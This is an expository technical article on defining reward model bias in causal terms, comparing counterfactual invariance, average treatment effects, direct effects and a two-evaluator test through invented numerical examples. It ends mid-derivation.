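# Defining reward model bias as an attribute's effect on reward with true quality held fixed

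## Reward models, quality and the causal terms in the definition

A reward model is a program, usually a fine-tuned language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these numbers in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect at the scale training needs. The numbers only approximate that judgement, and researchers have found that they rise and fall with features such as length, bold text and agreement with the user. This is usually called reward model bias, but people use the term loosely. One way to make it exact is to define it using causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something.

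*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to the question of what health benefits regular exercise has. The short one is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one runs to 41 words. It makes the same points in heavier language and adds mentions of jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. The pair is only an illustration, but over all the length pairs, the models in the study favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. If a reward model scores the long answer higher, is that a bias?

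Whether the higher score is a problem depends on why it went up. Only the long answer tells the reader how much exercise to do, so a reward model that gave credit for that extra fact would be working as intended. If 31 extra words that told the reader nothing would have raised the score just as much, the model is rewarding length rather than information.

Most papers describe bias in roughly this way. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes length bias as a preference for longer or shorter answers "independent of response quality", and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes it as high scores for long answers "regardless of the actual helpfulness". Reward models can also prefer brevity. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised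 them. These descriptions depend on the phrases "independent of" and "regardless of", which could refer either to correlations in a dataset or to what would happen to the score if somebody edited the answer. The two readings can lead to very different conclusions.

### How preference pairs become scores

The training data consist of comparisons. Someone, often a paid annotator, sees a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one. Nobody writes down a score, so the training procedure needs an assumption that connects hidden scores to visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

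P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and an answer that scores 1.5 higher than the other has a probability of about 82%.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. Developers often start from a language model already fine-tuned on good examples, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, they minimise the loss −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). This loss is 0.20 if the reward model scores the winner 1.5 above the loser, and 1.70 if it scores the winner 1.5 below.

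The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so preference data can determine reward differences but not absolute rewards, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. It therefore makes sense to define bias by comparing two answers to the same prompt, rather than from a single score.

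The loss also has no term for why annotators chose as they did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that longer answers are overrepresented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. In a sample of 2,500 training examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators choosing between a list-formatted answer and a plain one took the list 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were probably better answers, but a reward model can still lower its loss by rewarding list formatting itself, and nothing in the procedure penalises this as long as the formatting predicts the choices.

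Once they have the scores, developers can train on them. In reinforcement learning they adjust a language model π so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model π₀ that it started as. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is an average over prompts and the answers that π writes, KL measures how far apart the two models' outputs lie, and β sets the price of drifting. Developers can also leave the language model alone and use the scores to select. In best-of-n sampling, one of the uses that Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, list, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Under either use, a point of reward that comes from formatting counts exactly as much as a point that comes from being right.

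### Two routes from an attribute to the reward

A is an attribute of the answer, such as a list or a flattering opening, and equals 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not. R is the reward. Q is true quality, meaning how good the answer is by the standard that the developers want the reward to track. Researchers have to specify that standard, and different studies use different ones, such as the majority judgment of annotators, an expert's judgment or an answer key.

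The attribute can reach the reward along two routes:

- A → Q → R. The attribute makes the answer better or worse, and the reward follows the quality.
- A → R. The attribute moves the reward although the quality stays where it was.

In a perfect reward model, attribute A would affect reward only through quality. Under this definition, a reward model is biased towards A when A also affects reward directly, and the size of the bias is the size of that direct effect.

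Employment law has long used the same distinction. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) takes hiring discrimination as a model case. An applicant's sex may affect their qualifications, and qualifications affect who gets the job. A court in a discrimination case has to decide whether the employer would have acted differently had the applicant been of the other sex and everything else the same, not whether either of those effects exists. The definition of bias above has the same form, with the attribute in place of sex, quality in place of qualifications and the reward in place of the hiring decision.

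The table gives the causal terms in the notation of reward models. Q(a) is the quality an answer would have if its attribute were set to a, R(a, q) is the reward it would get if its attribute were set to a and its quality to q, and E is an average over prompts and answers.

| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Someone edits the answer so that the attribute takes the value a, whatever value it had before. | do(A = a) |
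| Potential outcome | The reward that the answer would get after that edit. | R(a) |
| Confounder | Something, U, that influences both the attribute and the reward, and so makes them move together even where the attribute has no effect. | A ← U → R |
| Mediator | Something that the attribute changes and that in turn changes the reward; here, quality. | A → Q → R |
| Total effect | The average change in reward from adding the attribute, by whatever route. | E[R(1) − R(0)] |
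| Controlled direct effect | The average change in reward from adding the attribute while quality stays at a level q that the investigator picks. | E[R(1, q) − R(0, q)] |
| Natural direct effect | The average change in reward from adding the attribute while quality stays at whatever level each answer had without it. | E[R(1, Q(0)) − R(0, Q(0))] |

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992, and Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it the "natural direct effect."

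In medicine, all these effects are hard to measure because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same problem in human preference data, where an annotator has judged one pair of answers but not its many variants. Reward models are easier to study in this respect, because anyone with access can score two versions of an answer, and scoring one does not affect the score of the other. But the investigator still lacks a second version that is identical except in A, and a way to measure Q.

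### An example with numbers

Let A be "includes a worked example", and let C be the rest of the answer's merit: its accuracy, its clarity and so on. Suppose that a worked example adds one point of quality, and that the reward model tracks quality perfectly except for a bonus of half a point for worked examples:

Q = A + C

R = Q + 0.5A

(Quality and reward share a scale here, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real reward models offer no such convenience.)

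An answer with C = 2 has quality 2 and reward 2 without a worked example. Adding one raises its quality to 3 and its reward to 3.5, so the total effect on reward is 1.5.

The controlled direct effect holds quality at a chosen level, such as 3. The reward is then 3.5 with the worked example and 3 without it, a difference of 0.5, and any other level gives the same difference. The natural direct effect holds quality at 2, the answer's level without the example, and the reward rises from 2 to 2.5, again by 0.5. The other 1 point of the total 1.5-point increase comes from the answer's improved quality, so the bias is 0.5. Counterfactual invariance requires the reward to stay the same whatever value the attribute takes, so imposing it on worked examples would rule out the entire 1.5-point increase.

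If a worked example adds half a point of reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an answer with one a 62% chance of beating an equally good answer without one. In best-of-n sampling, an answer of quality 3 with an example (reward 3.5) beats an answer of quality 3.4 without one (reward 3.4), so the developer keeps the worse answer.

The total effect can also hide a bias. Suppose the attribute in the worked example is instead a paragraph of padding that lowers quality by half a point and receives the same half-point bonus, so that Q = C − 0.5A and R = Q + 0.5A. Adding the padding leaves the reward unchanged, so the total effect is zero, but the bias is still 0.5. Pearl gives a similar medical example, taken from Hesslow, in which a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis. Finding no overall change in thrombosis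 among women on the pill would not show that the pill has no direct effect on thrombosis.

In both examples the controlled and the natural direct effect agree, and the direct effect plus the effect through quality equals the total effect. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models, but reward models are neural networks and need not be linear. Suppose that the reward model adds the half-point for a worked example only when the answer's quality is at least 3. Adding a worked example to the answer with C = 2 still raises its reward from 2 to 3.5. If its quality is held at the original 2, however, the example adds nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. The controlled direct effect at quality 3 is 0.5. Raising the quality from 2 to 3 by other means, with no worked example, adds 1. The natural direct effect and the effect through quality therefore sum to 1, not the total of 1.5, because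 the remaining half-point requires both the example and the higher quality. In Pearl's version, a patient takes aspirin only when under treatment, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. An investigator who reports a direct effect for a real reward model should therefore say at what level of quality it holds.

### Why a correlation gives neither number

This example uses invented numbers. Reward is again R = Q + 0.5A, but the investigator cannot edit answers and has only a dataset of six that the reward model has already scored.

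| Answer | A | C | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The answers with a worked example have an average reward of 4.5 and the others an average of 2, a gap of 2.5. The correlation between A and R is 0.84. Neither the gap nor the correlation is an estimate of the total effect, which is 1.5, or of the bias, which is 0.5. The gap exceeds the total effect by 1 because C averages 3 among the answers with an example and 2 among the rest. Perhaps careful writers both add examples and get their facts right, in which case the writer's care is a confounder.

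A different dataset can reverse the sign of the difference in average reward. If the three answers with examples had C = 1, 2 and 3, and the three without had C = 3, 4 and 5, the average rewards would be 3.5 and 4. The same reward model, with the same bonus for worked examples, would then appear to penalize them.

An investigator who could see every column could calculate both the total effect and the bias. Answers 1 and 5 have the same C, so the total effect is the difference between their rewards, 1.5. Answers 1 and 6 have the same Q, so the bias is the difference between theirs, 0.5. But a real dataset has no column for C, and any column for Q is somebody's judgement. Answers 1 and 6 also have equal quality only because answer 6 makes up for its missing example elsewhere, which suggests that A can be hard to separate from Q.

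Reber and colleagues state the general point in two formulas. The naive measure, E[R | A = 1] − E[R | A = 0], is the average reward of answers with the attribute minus the average reward of answers without it. The causal measure, E[R(1) − R(0)], is the average difference in reward between versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. In their example dataset, very negative texts also tend to contain typos and sloppy formatting. A reward model that responded to typos but not to sentiment would still show a large reward gap between positive and negative texts. Collecting more data does not help, because the naive measure still converges to the wrong quantity.

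A confounder can also lie outside the answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. In preference data from a mixed population, jargon will correlate with approval partly because of who asked the question.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines the strength of a bias as the average difference in reward over counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute. Its appendix describes the naive measure, the difference between conditional averages, as natural, but sets it aside because answers with a given attribute may be very rare and hard to sample. The six answers above give a stronger reason to reject that measure, because it would be wrong about the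 attribute's effect even if such answers were easy to sample.

Some papers still argue from correlation, sometimes to defend a reward model. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor in the reward model's decisions. That may well be true, but these figures can't establish it because they don't hold quality fixed. If the longer candidates were also more complete, quality could explain the entire correlation. If they tended to ramble, their lower quality would have reduced their reward while their length raised it, and the direct effect of length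 could be much larger than the correlation suggests.

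## Four formal definitions and the verdicts they give

Researchers have proposed several causal definitions of reward model bias, which can lead to different conclusions about the same reward model. Counterfactual invariance requires that the attribute have no effect on the reward. The average treatment effect measures how much the attribute changes the reward on average, and the direct effect measures how much it changes the reward with quality held fixed. The two-evaluator test compares the reward model's preferences with those of another judge.

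### How each definition works

Counterfactual invariance comes from research on text classifiers. Developers often test a classifier by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review, and checking whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned passing such tests into a formal condition. Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply it to reward models. They write T for a prompt together with its answer, and T(z) for the version that would have existed if the attribute had taken the value z and nothing else had been different. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant if

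r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′

For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, this means R(1) = R(0) for every answer, except in cases with probability zero. Wang and colleagues define "debiased" this way.

The average treatment effect, which Reber and colleagues use, is the total effect from the previous section:

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

X is a random prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the answer with and without the attribute. The effect measures how sensitive the reward is to the attribute, so a large value isn't necessarily bad. Reber and colleagues list helpfulness and correctness as attributes one might study, and a reward model that didn't respond to those would be useless. But someone still has to decide how large the effect should be.

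The average also depends on which answers it includes. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect among answers that have the attribute from the effect among answers that lack it, and warn that the two can differ substantially. Suppose again that a worked example gets its half-point bonus only when the answer's quality is at least 3. In the six-answer dataset above, the effect is 1.5 among the answers with a worked example. Among the answers without one, it is about 1.33, because the weakest of them would reach a quality of only 2 with an example, which is too low for the bonus.

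The direct effect with quality held fixed is the definition of bias that the previous section introduced:

E[R(1, q) − R(0, q)]

Pearl also gives a yes-or-no version, in which a direct effect exists if changing the cause changes the outcome for at least one level of the mediator. By that standard, a reward model is unbiased only if R(1, q) = R(0, q) for every answer and every level of quality.

Other papers use the term "controlled direct effect" for different quantities. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* holds fixed the activity of neurons that track spurious features and lets the rest of the answer affect the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses the term for a feature's direct effect on the true reward, not on the reward model's score. Under its causal interpretation, a feature is spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features.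 Length could therefore be spurious even if longer answers were better, as long as the improvement came from the extra facts. The paper says preference data alone can't identify the direct effect without strong assumptions.

The two-evaluator test comes from *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. It compares the average reward difference R(A) with the preferences of a reference judge, for which the study used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge sees both versions of an answer. Each pair counts as 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 if it is a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the version without it. J(A) is the average over pairs, and the attribute is a bias if

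R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

In words, the reward model favours the attribute and the judge disfavours it.

### Applying the definitions to the same reward models

The worked-example case had Q = A + C and R = Q + 0.5A. To cover other cases as well, let k be the quality that an attribute adds and b the extra reward that the model gives for it:

Q = kA + C

R = Q + bA = (k + b)A + C

Adding the attribute changes quality by k and reward by k + b. With quality held fixed, it changes reward by b. The table assumes the reference judge always prefers the better answer and declares a tie when the two are equally good.

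| Case | k | b | Counterfactual invariance | Average effect | Direct effect | Two-evaluator test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, R = Q + 0.5A | 1 | 0.5 | Fails | 1.5 | 0.5 | No bias |
| Worked example, perfect model R = Q | 1 | 0 | Fails | 1 | 0 | No bias |
| Attribute with no effect on quality | 0 | 0.5 | Fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | No bias |
| Padding, bonus equal to the harm | −0.5 | 0.5 | Passes | 0 | 0.5 | No bias |
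| Padding, bonus larger than the harm | −0.5 | 0.8 | Fails | 0.3 | 0.8 | Bias |
| Padding, perfect model R = Q | −0.5 | 0 | Fails | −0.5 | 0 | No bias |

The perfect model fails counterfactual invariance because its reward rises by 1 when an answer gains a worked example, even though the example improves the answer by 1. To pass, the model would need b = −1, which gives R = C and no credit for worked examples. It would then score an answer of quality 2.1 without an example above one of quality 3 with an example. For padding, invariance gets the first and last verdicts backwards. The model whose bonus exactly cancels the harm passes, and the perfect model fails because it lowers the reward for padding.

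The average effects for worked examples, 1.5 and 1, are both positive, and neither number shows which model is biased. Subtracting the 1 point that the example deserves would isolate the bias, but only because quality and reward share a scale here. A model with R = 2Q would rank every answer as the perfect model does and have a direct effect of zero, but its average effect would be 2, larger than the biased model's. The direct effect compares answers of equal quality, so an investigator needs to know when two answers are equally good but not how many points of reward a point of quality is worth.

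The two-evaluator test finds no bias in either worked-example model because it compares only the direction of preferences, and both models favour worked examples, as the judge does. In terms of k and b, the test reports a bias only when the attribute lowers quality and the bonus is large enough to outweigh the harm. It therefore misses a reward model that gives too much weight to a good attribute, even though such a bonus can make best-of-n sampling pick the worse answer, as in the earlier example.

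The comparison uses only directions because the judge gives a preference, not a score, so there is no number to subtract from the reward difference. A positive result is also a fairly strong finding, since it means that an edit that makes answers worse, by the judge's preference, tends to raise their reward.

Even so, the test can find bias in a perfect reward model, because R(A) is the average change in reward and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the attribute. Suppose an attribute improves 40% of answers by 3 points and makes the other 60% worse by 1 point. For a perfect reward model, R(A) is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which counts as favouring the attribute. A judge that always picks the better answer prefers the attribute in only 40% of pairs, so J(A) is 0.4. The test therefore finds a bias even though the model and the judge agree on every pair. Defining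 R(A) as the share of pairs in which the attribute raises the reward would avoid this.

Averages can also hide a bias. If a reward model adds half a point for lists on how-to questions and subtracts half a point for lists on other prompts, the average effect over an even mixture of the two is zero. The average direct effect can be zero for the same reason. Counterfactual invariance would detect the bias because it applies to each answer separately, and Pearl's yes-or-no version of the direct effect would detect it too. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* reduces the problem by searching within one type of prompt at a time.

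### When the attribute has no effect on quality

If k = 0, the attribute affects the reward only directly, so the total and direct effects are equal. A perfect model's reward then would not change with the attribute, and counterfactual invariance is the right requirement. The three definitions agree in this case unless positive and negative effects cancel in an average.

The two-evaluator test still can't detect a bias towards a useless attribute unless the judge slightly prefers responses without it. An accurate judge would call every pair a tie, which gives J(A) = 0.5, and the test requires a value below 0.5.

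Some papers assume that k = 0 from the start. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides an answer's attributes into causal and spurious ones, and writes the true reward as a formula in which every spurious attribute has a coefficient of zero. As long as changing a spurious attribute doesn't also change a causal one, it can't change the true reward, and the definitions agree.

This assumption is reasonable for some attributes and doubtful for others. Swapping one person's name for another should rarely change how good an answer is. But Wang and colleagues' main example is length, and they write that a reward model free of length bias should be invariant to changes in length. The long answer about exercise was longer partly because it contained useful advice, and a reward unaffected by any consequence of length would also be unaffected by that advice.

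Veitch and colleagues use Z for information that "should not influence predictions", and they leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application. Their definition depends on that judgement and can't be used to make it. If an analyst chooses an attribute that does improve answers, a reward model can satisfy the definition only by ignoring the improvement.

### Which parts of an answer an invariant model can use

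To show what gets lost, Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts by how each relates to the attribute Z and to the label Y that the classifier predicts. In their main example, a product review, Z is the reviewer's sentiment and Y is the number of readers who marked the review as helpful. Their argument depends only on these causal relationships, so they don't try to name every feature of the review.

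Wang and colleagues use the same division for a prompt and answer T, with L for the human preference label.

| Part of the text | Veitch and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | In the worked-example case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute does not affect it, but it may affect the label. | X_Z^⊥ | T^{Z,⊥} | The answer's accuracy and clarity, C |
| It does not affect the label, but the attribute may affect it. | X_Y^⊥ | T^{L,⊥} | A heading above the example that annotators ignore |
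| The attribute affects it, and it affects the label. | X_{Y∧Z} | T^{Z∧L} | The explanation that the example provides |

(A sentence in *Beyond Reward Hacking* says that T^{L,⊥} is independent of Z. This appears to be a slip, because that part may well depend on the attribute. The argument needs T^{Z,⊥}, which is also what the caption to the paper's causal diagram says.)

A predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it depends only on the part of the input that the attribute doesn't affect. It must therefore ignore X_{Y∧Z}, even though that part affects the label. In the review example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, and readers may find the detail helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use detail that results from the enthusiasm.

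Veitch and colleagues prove that this can make an invariant predictor worse than necessary. The best invariant predictor leaves out X_{Y∧Z} even when including it would help under every distribution the predictor might meet. In an extreme case from their proof, the attribute fully determines the text and the text fully determines the label. A predictor could then get every label right from the text, but an invariant predictor has to give the same output for every text. Invariance loses nothing when the association is what they call "purely spurious". In that case, once the attribute and the part of the text it doesn't affect are known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

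In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) describe an answer by hidden variables and call a variable "bias-free" if it is statistically independent of the spurious attribute. They point out that a reward model built only on bias-free variables is counterfactually invariant. But two variables can be statistically dependent without one causing the other. If the longer answers in a dataset also happen to be more accurate, accuracy depends statistically on length and is classed among the spurious variables.

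### Testing for invariance without edited answers

An ordinary dataset contains each answer in only one version, so nobody can check r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) directly. Writing the other version is also hard. In an example from Wang and colleagues, somebody would have to take an answer of length 100 and write the answer that would have existed at length 50. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. They found two, and which one applies depends on how the labels came about.

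In the helpfulness example, the text causes the label, because readers see the review before they vote. In another of their examples, where the attribute is a film's genre, the reviewer already has a star rating in mind and writes text to explain it, so the label causes the text. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among items with the same".

| How the data came about | Condition on an invariant predictor f |
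|---|---|
| The label causes the text. | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| The text causes the label. The attribute and label may share an outside cause, but they don't influence which items enter the dataset. | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text causes the label, and the association is purely spurious. The attribute and label may influence which items enter the dataset, but they share no outside cause. | f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

The film reviews show why the label sometimes has to be held fixed. Suppose the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many, but horror films do only if they are excellent. Reviews of horror films will then be more positive on average, so a predictor that ignores genre and uses only the reviewer's opinion will correctly predict more stars for horror. It would look biased if we compared all horror reviews with all romantic comedy reviews, but not if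 we compared only the five-star reviews of each.

For the helpfulness votes, holding the label fixed can make a predictor look biased against positive reviews even though sentiment has no effect on it. Suppose that books get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books are also quicker to mark a review as helpful. Positive reviews then get some of their votes because they are about books, so a negative review with just as many votes is more likely to have earned them through its content. Among reviews with equal votes, a predictor that uses only content unaffected by sentiment will therefore tend to score the negative ones higher. If votes are not held fixed, that content is independent of sentiment in their causal graph, and so are the predictions.

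Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice of condition matters in practice by training text classifiers with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. The penalty measured the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two values of the attribute, either over all the data or separately within each label.

In one experiment they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews. They made the suffix correlate with the star rating, trained the classifiers, and then swapped the suffixes. The label causes the text here, so in theory the penalty should be applied within each label. With that penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty, which also greatly reduced accuracy when it was strong. In a second experiment they swapped positive and negative adjectives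 in real reviews. The wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to this swap than no penalty did.

Preference data have the same structure as the helpfulness votes, because annotators read the answers before choosing. Wang and colleagues therefore derive independence without holding the label fixed, f(T) ⊥ Z. They also train a version that imposes independence separately among chosen and rejected answers, because they say developers mostly care about how well a model produces the chosen answers. They don't derive this second condition from their causal diagram. The last row of the table could justify it if the dataset's curators had selected answers by attribute and label, but only if the association were purely spurious and had no outside cause.

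### Why a preference label cannot stand in for quality

The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y closely resembles holding quality fixed. If the label Y were true quality, the condition would require the reward to have the same distribution with and without the attribute among equally good answers. The perfect model R = Q would always pass. The model with a half-point bonus would fail on the six-answer dataset, where answers 1 and 6 both have quality 3 but rewards of 3.5 and 3. Even the perfect model would fail the unconditional version, f(X) ⊥ Z, whenever answers with the attribute were better on average.

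Veitch and colleagues connect the two conditions with research on fairness, where Z might be an applicant's sex. Independence over everyone is "demographic parity", under which men and women get the same distribution of predictions. Independence within each label is "equalized odds", under which the distributions have to match only among people with the same true outcome. The hiring case in the previous section had a similar structure, with qualifications held fixed, and the answer there also depends on whether the recorded qualifications are accurate or reflect an assessor's bias.

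Annotators can be biased in this way. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their causal diagram with an arrow directly from the attribute to the preference label. In an invented example, an answer is either good (Q = 1) or bad (Q = 0), and it either opens with flattery (A = 1) or doesn't. The four combinations are equally common, and flattery has no effect on quality. Annotators approve of every answer that is good or flattering. One reward model scores quality perfectly, and the other reproduces the annotators' judgments.

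| Answer | Q | A | Annotators | Perfect model's reward | Copying model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, flattering | 1 | 1 | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| Good, plain | 1 | 0 | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, flattering | 0 | 1 | Approve | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, plain | 0 | 0 | Reject | 0 | 0 |

Among the approved answers, the perfect model gives the flattering ones an average reward of 0.5 and the plain one a reward of 1. This difference breaks the condition, and it arises because a plain answer had to be good to win approval, while a flattering one did not. The copying model satisfies the condition because it gives every approved answer 1, even though flattery directly raises its reward for bad answers by a full point. Holding the annotators' label fixed therefore gives the wrong verdict on both the perfect model and the biased copying model.

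The copying model passes because it reproduces the label, and any model that did so would pass regardless of what the annotators liked. Adding annotators helps only if their biases differ. Ng and colleagues offer a method that identifies the bias-free variables as those that influence every annotator's judgements, so the spurious attribute need not be known in advance. This works only if no spurious variable influences all of them. If every annotator liked flattery, the method would classify flattery as a bias-free variable.

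Preference labels also contain less information than a measure of quality would. "Chosen" means only that an annotator preferred the answer to the alternative. A mediocre answer can be chosen over a terrible one, and an excellent answer can be rejected for a slightly better one. Two chosen answers may differ greatly in quality, so comparing chosen answers with each other doesn't hold quality fixed, even if the annotators are unbiased.

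### Independence does not prove invariance

Passing the right condition still doesn't show that a reward model is invariant. Suppose that half the prompts are how-to questions, and that half the answers to each kind of prompt use a list. A reward model gives these scores:

| | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| How-to question | 1 | −1 |
| Other question | −1 | 1 |

Half the answers with lists get a reward of 1 and half get −1. The same is true of the answers without lists, so the reward is independent of the attribute. But adding a list changes the reward by 2 points on every prompt, raising it for how-to questions and lowering it for the rest. Veitch and colleagues point out that independence concerns only the overall distribution of rewards, while invariance concerns what happens to each answer.

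Independence can also fail to detect an effect that has the same sign for every answer. Suppose an attribute has no effect on quality but adds half a point to the reward. If the answers with the attribute have C = 1, 2 and 3, their rewards are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. If the answers without it happen to have C = 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, their rewards are also 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. This could happen if less careful writers used the attribute more often. Veitch and colleagues mention this kind of outside cause, which influences both the attribute and the text, as a reason independence doesn't rule out a causal effect.

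*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends the theory to general causal graphs. It derives the independences that invariance requires by finding adjustment sets, which are sets of variables that remove confounding when held fixed. It treats the converse, that independence implies invariance, as a separate question. Veitch and colleagues regard the gap between independence and invariance as a basic limit of data in which nobody has changed the attribute.

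In some preference data, an invariant model won't satisfy f(T) ⊥ Z. The theorem assumes that the part of the text the attribute doesn't affect is also statistically independent of the attribute. In the six-answer dataset it isn't, because C averages 3 among answers with a worked example and 2 among the others. The model R = C is invariant to worked examples, but its average reward differs between the two groups, so it violates the condition. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method throws away too much information in such cases. Here, a penalty on the difference in average rewards would push the reward model to stop rewarding accuracy.

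## When the attribute is part of what makes an answer good

The diagram A → Q → R is a convenient shorthand, since a reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer's text. Anyone who judges the answer's quality also works from the text. Reward and quality are therefore both functions of the same text, and an investigator can change only the text.

Some attributes can change without affecting an answer's quality. Putting three spaces between sentences instead of one leaves the answer as good as it was, so an investigator can compare the two versions and call any difference in reward a bias. Completeness, however, is a constitutive attribute, meaning that it is part of quality and not a separate cause of it. An answer that omits half the steps of a repair is worse because the steps are missing. An investigator who adds the steps but wants to keep quality the same has to make the answer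 worse in some other way, and the formula R(1, q) − R(0, q) doesn't specify which way.

### From triple spaces to helpfulness

Most attributes that people worry about lie somewhere between the two extremes in this table.

| Attribute | Is it part of quality? | What happens when someone changes only the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between sentences | Never | The answer stays equally good. |
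| Length | Only through what the extra words contain | Extra facts can improve the answer, and repetition makes it worse. |
| A numbered list | On some prompts | Someone changing a tyre can keep their place in a list, but a list would look odd in a letter of condolence. |
| Hedging | When the evidence is uncertain | The answer becomes better or worse calibrated. |
| Helpfulness | Always, and for some developers it is all of quality | The quality changes by definition. |

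Hedging shows how an attribute can be inseparable from quality without being good in itself. Suppose a language model answers 100 history questions, gets 70 right and writes "probably" in every answer. If readers take "probably" to mean a chance of about 70%, the wording matches the model's accuracy. Deleting the word doesn't change any factual claim, but all the answers now sound certain and 30 of them are wrong. Calibration depends on how well the wording matches the accuracy, so removing the hedges makes it worse unless which answers are right also changes.

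The extreme case is helpfulness, which Reber and colleagues treat as an attribute that a language model can raise or lower without changing writing style, sentiment or topic. This works for the total effect, which is what they measure. But if the developers' standard of quality is helpfulness, a direct effect makes no sense, because measuring it would require making an answer more helpful while keeping it exactly as helpful as before.

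### Compensated changes

Suppose that three features make up an answer's quality: completeness (a), accuracy (b) and politeness (c). The reward model gives too much weight to completeness and too little to politeness:

Q = 2a + 4b + c

R = 3a + 4b + 0.5c

The numbers are invented, and this derivation is an illustration, not a result from the reward model literature. Raising completeness by 1 adds 2 points of quality and 3 points of reward. To hold quality fixed, the investigator has to remove those 2 points of quality elsewhere. The whole edit is a compensated change. (Economists do something similar when they ask how a price rise would affect a shopper who also got just enough extra income to be as well off as before.)

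| Change made along with raising completeness by 1 | Change in quality | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy by 0.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Lower politeness by 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Lower accuracy by 0.25 and politeness by 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Lower accuracy by 1 and raise politeness by 2 | 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |

The edit in each row changes completeness and holds quality fixed, so each row applies the definition correctly. But the bias towards completeness is 1, 2, 1.5 or 0, depending on the row. Lowering accuracy by 2 and raising politeness by 6 would make it −2. An investigator could reasonably exclude edits that also improve something else, but the remaining edits can still give any value from 1 to 2.

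The general case explains when this happens. Let w be the true worth of a feature and v its weight in the reward model. Raising the attribute by 1 adds w_a to quality, and the investigator can cancel this by lowering some other feature j by w_a / w_j. The reward then changes by

v_a − w_a × (v_j / w_j)

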